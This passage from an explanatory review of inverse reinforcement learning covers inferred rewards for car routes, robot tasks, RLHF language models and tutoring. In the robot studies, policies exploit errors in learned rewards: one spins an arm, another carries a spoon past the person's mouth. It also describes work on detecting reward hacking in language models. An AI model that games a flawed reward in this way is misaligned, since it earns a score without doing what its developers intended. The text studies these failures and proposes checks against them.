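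The behavioural models also score almost the same on exact matches. The best versions of the Boltzmann model, maximum entropy and a hybrid of the two with shortest-path planning matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of car trips in the nine cities, although such models can infer different preferences from the same log. Using another measure can reverse a ranking. Under maximum entropy, a separate reward for each segment gave more exact matches than a weighted sum of features, 49.2% against 45.2%. But the average negative log probability of the driven routes, where lower is better, was 26.7 with the separate rewards and 4.4 with the weighted sum.

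The engineers also tested rewards outside the regions where they had learned them. Accuracy fell in most cases, by as much as 9.1% for a reward learned in Barcelona and used in Syracuse. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but local quirks in the map data could also produce it.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Testing an inferred reward on logged trips checks it only on routes people took, but a planner also considers routes nobody took. Suppose the commuter's usual route scores −20, and 100 routes missing from the log have true scores of −30. If the inferred scores of those routes have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them appears better than the usual route. The planner will then choose one of them and lose 10 points. With only ten such routes, the chance is 21%, so a planner that searches more routes can end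 up with a worse one.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem on three simulated robot tasks. They produced trajectories of varying quality by adding noise to a skilled policy, and used the true reward to rank 52,326 pairs of them. They trained a reward network on these rankings with the same loss as T-REX. They then trained new policies on the learned reward and on the true reward.

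| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor reinforcement learning cannot explain these failures, because the failed policies scored higher than the successful ones under the learned reward. On the reaching task, the totals were 45.0 for the failed policies and 3.4 for the successful ones.

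In the reaching data, fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The new policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any training trajectory, which earned more reward than reaching the target. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

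Two further experiments are directly relevant to flawed logs. When Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food from the reward network, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy that also could not observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information had damaged the reward rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

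The other experiment added noise to the rankings. Test accuracy stayed high, but the performance of the resulting policies collapsed. The rewards learned from noisy rankings were even closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect rankings on the training states, but further from it on the states that the new policies reached.

One remedy is to penalise a policy for straying from the data, as conservative offline methods do. Tien and colleagues tried this, using a second network to estimate how far the policy had strayed. The penalty made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit errors in that network too.

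### Training a fresh policy

Many methods learn a policy and a reward together, and researchers often report only that policy's performance. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) instead froze the finished reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. The rewards were learned from comparisons of short trajectories in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with ten runs per setting and five new policies per run. Training the original policy for longer during reward learning, up to 8 million steps instead of 1 million, improved that policy but made the new ones worse.

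The number of comparisons was the same in every setting. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the well-practised policy produced mostly good trajectories, so the reward network learned little about how to progress from bad behaviour to good, which an untrained policy needs. The effect did not appear in their small gridworlds, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, rewards inferred from expert logs could have the same problem, because those logs contain mostly good behaviour by design.

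In one gridworld with two rooms, the agent earned a reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies seldom visited the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes gave high rewards there by chance. Almost half the new policies did substantially worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging works because chance errors differ between networks, so it would not remove an error that all five learned from the same mismatched GPS trips.

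Both studies used comparisons, which usually contain more information about a reward than demonstrations alone. Inference from demonstrations can also fail in its own way. The projection algorithm's latest weights only correct the current mixture of policies, so in the highway example a new policy trained on them alone would avoid the right lane, where the expert spends most of the time. But McKinney and colleagues cite an IRL method by Ni and colleagues whose rewards did train new policies to the expert's level.

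More recent work evaluates a reward partly by training new policies on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward and learns a correction from feedback. New policies trained on the repaired rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. But the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, because the reward may become unreliable with longer optimisation.

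### Recovering a language model's training reward

Researchers can use language models to test reward inference against a known reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to write text that scores highly under a reward model. Researchers who choose the reward model themselves can treat the trained language model as the expert, infer a reward from its text and compare that with the reward they chose.

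Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used a toxicity classifier as the true reward. To infer it, they paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher. The inferred rewards correctly classified 84.2% and 88.5% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic.

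Both inferred rewards were more accurate than the true reward on this test, so they must disagree with it on some sentences. Accuracy here measures agreement with the sentences' labels, not with the reward that trained the model.

Joselowitz and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to train the models again. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts. The last column shows the results of training with a reward inferred from a model whose RLHF training had gone badly.

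| Model | Before RLHF | True reward | Inferred reward | Inferred from a badly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. For the larger one, the true reward reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so the close match is weak evidence. The researchers had also sorted the text by toxicity before the inference began. Their experiment shows that IRL can reconstruct a goal the analyst already suspects, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

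They also saved 60 versions of the inferred reward for the smaller model during training. Eight of the good versions classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

Two follow-up studies from the same group address this ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and reports better results on toxicity than earlier IRL methods. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards. It divides the pairs into five rounds and uses each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

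The retraining is the most informative part of the study. A language model retrained with the average reward after one round learned to write repetitive or broken-off text, which avoids toxic words but is useless. With the rewards from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and the text stayed fluent and relevant. This is good evidence that the extra data removed harmful errors from the reward.

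Bou and colleagues also cite the shrinking posterior as evidence that the ambiguity has decreased. This evidence is weaker, because their approximation treats the reward weights as independent. For example, the commuter's w and cost per minute can rise together without changing the predictions. An approximation that ignores this link can give a narrow posterior for both when neither is well known.

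They suggest using the reward's uncertainty to flag unfamiliar text, and report a correlation of 0.989 between it and distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the form of the model, since the variance of a weighted sum with independent weights grows as the features move away from their average. The flag is a useful warning, but low uncertainty does not show that the reward is right. Results were weaker for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. The inferred reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly with a model of 1 billion parameters and 72.9% with one of 8 billion.

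*IR³* (2026) examines the inferred reward for features linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) infers a reward from human demonstrations and uses it to pick the best of several answers or to train the model further. It reports improvements over the original model and further gains after ordinary supervised training. Both methods limit how far the model can exploit errors in the reward, because picking among answers considers only text the model has already written, and the training penalises large departures from the model's starting behaviour.

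### A classroom trial

Islam tested two learned policies on real students, in a homework assignment for an undergraduate computer science course in spring 2026. The study was completed by 104 students. In two of the three groups, students chose among the tutoring system's usual three ways of working on each problem, and a policy overrode choices that differed from its own. One policy imitated the decisions of 244 earlier students and gave more weight to those who had learned more, as in HALIDE. The other used reinforcement learning to maximise learning gains, based on records from 2,716 students. In the third group, which Islam calls "Expert", the software chose at random among the three options, all designed by experts.

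| | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Final test score | 0.908 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| Average normalised gain | 0.685 | 0.485 | 0.331 |
| Hours of training | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Choices overridden | 28.2% | 66.7% | does not apply |

The normalised gain is the improvement in a student's score divided by the largest improvement possible. Given the reported spread of scores, the average gain under the imitation policy was about 0.47 standard deviations higher than under the reinforcement learning policy and 0.56 higher than under random choice. These effects would be worthwhile in a classroom, but the evidence for them is weak.

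None of the tests comparing learning outcomes across all three groups reached significance. For the final test score, adjusted for the score before training, the p-value was 0.084, and group membership explained about 6% of the remaining variance. Islam relies on one-sided comparisons, which can detect only an advantage for the imitation policy. In these comparisons, the imitation policy beat random choice on four of five measures but beat the reinforcement learning policy on only one (p = 0.048). A two-sided test would roughly double that p-value.

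Islam excluded students with perfect scores before training, which left only 16 in the random group, and added 11 from the previous year. Their earlier scores were similar, but they were not part of the random assignment. The normalised gain also exaggerates losses by strong students. A student who drops from 0.9 to 0.6 gets −3, the lowest value in the random group. Excluding the one student with that value would raise the group's average from 0.33 to 0.46.

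Students under the imitation policy spent 37% longer in training than those under the reinforcement learning policy. Islam interprets this as greater engagement, but the policies also assigned different work. The imitation policy had students solve the problem alone on 82% of decisions, while the reinforcement learning policy gave them a worked example on 77%. Solving a problem probably takes longer than reading a solution, and the extra practice could explain the imitation group's better scores.

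Always having students solve the problem alone would have produced nearly the same lessons as the imitation policy. The trial had no group taught this way, so we cannot tell whether learning from the 244 students improved on that rule. The trial also did not test an inferred reward, because the imitation method produces only a policy. It did measure how much students learned, which Islam's earlier tests on logged choices could not.

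### Checks that need no true reward

An analyst with an old log can still look for many of these failures, for example by freezing the inferred reward, training several new policies from different random starting points, and watching how they behave. If a new policy has a much higher inferred reward than the demonstrations and spends its time in states that aren't in the log, someone should inspect it before anyone uses it. The policy may have found a real improvement, as T-REX sometimes did, or it may be exploiting an error in the reward, for example by spinning its arm.

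Another check is to test the inferred reward in a changed environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that produced almost the same behaviour as the true one in two gridworlds, but would have sent the agent to a worthless object in a third. For road data, an analyst can train on trips from before roadworks and test on trips during them. The commuter's earlier trips could not distinguish w = 1 from w = 8, but trips during roadworks on the river road could.

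It also helps to plan with several rewards from the feasible set instead of one. If the roadworks add ten minutes to the river road, the planner takes the main road for every w between 0.8 and 2.8 and the river road for every higher value. If the plausible values all lie on one side of 2.8, the remaining ambiguity does not affect the decision. For rewards with many parts, the STARC distance that Skalse and Abate use can show which candidates rank policies differently.

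The log processing needs testing in the same way. An analyst can vary the GPS matching settings, the threshold for ending a trip or the length of a time step within reasonable limits, and repeat the inference each time. With route A's logged share at 58%, drivers prefer A if the software wrongly assigns fewer than 16% of B trips to A, and B if it assigns more. Reporting the 16% figure lets readers see how accurate the matching has to be.

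Finally, the analyst can ask people about cases where the candidate rewards disagree. If the river road took 30 minutes and the main road 20, a commuter with w above 2 would still take the river road, so one answer would rule out a large part of the range. Asking about the usual travel times would add little. People do not always do what they say they would, so it is better to ask about a delay they remember than an imaginary one.
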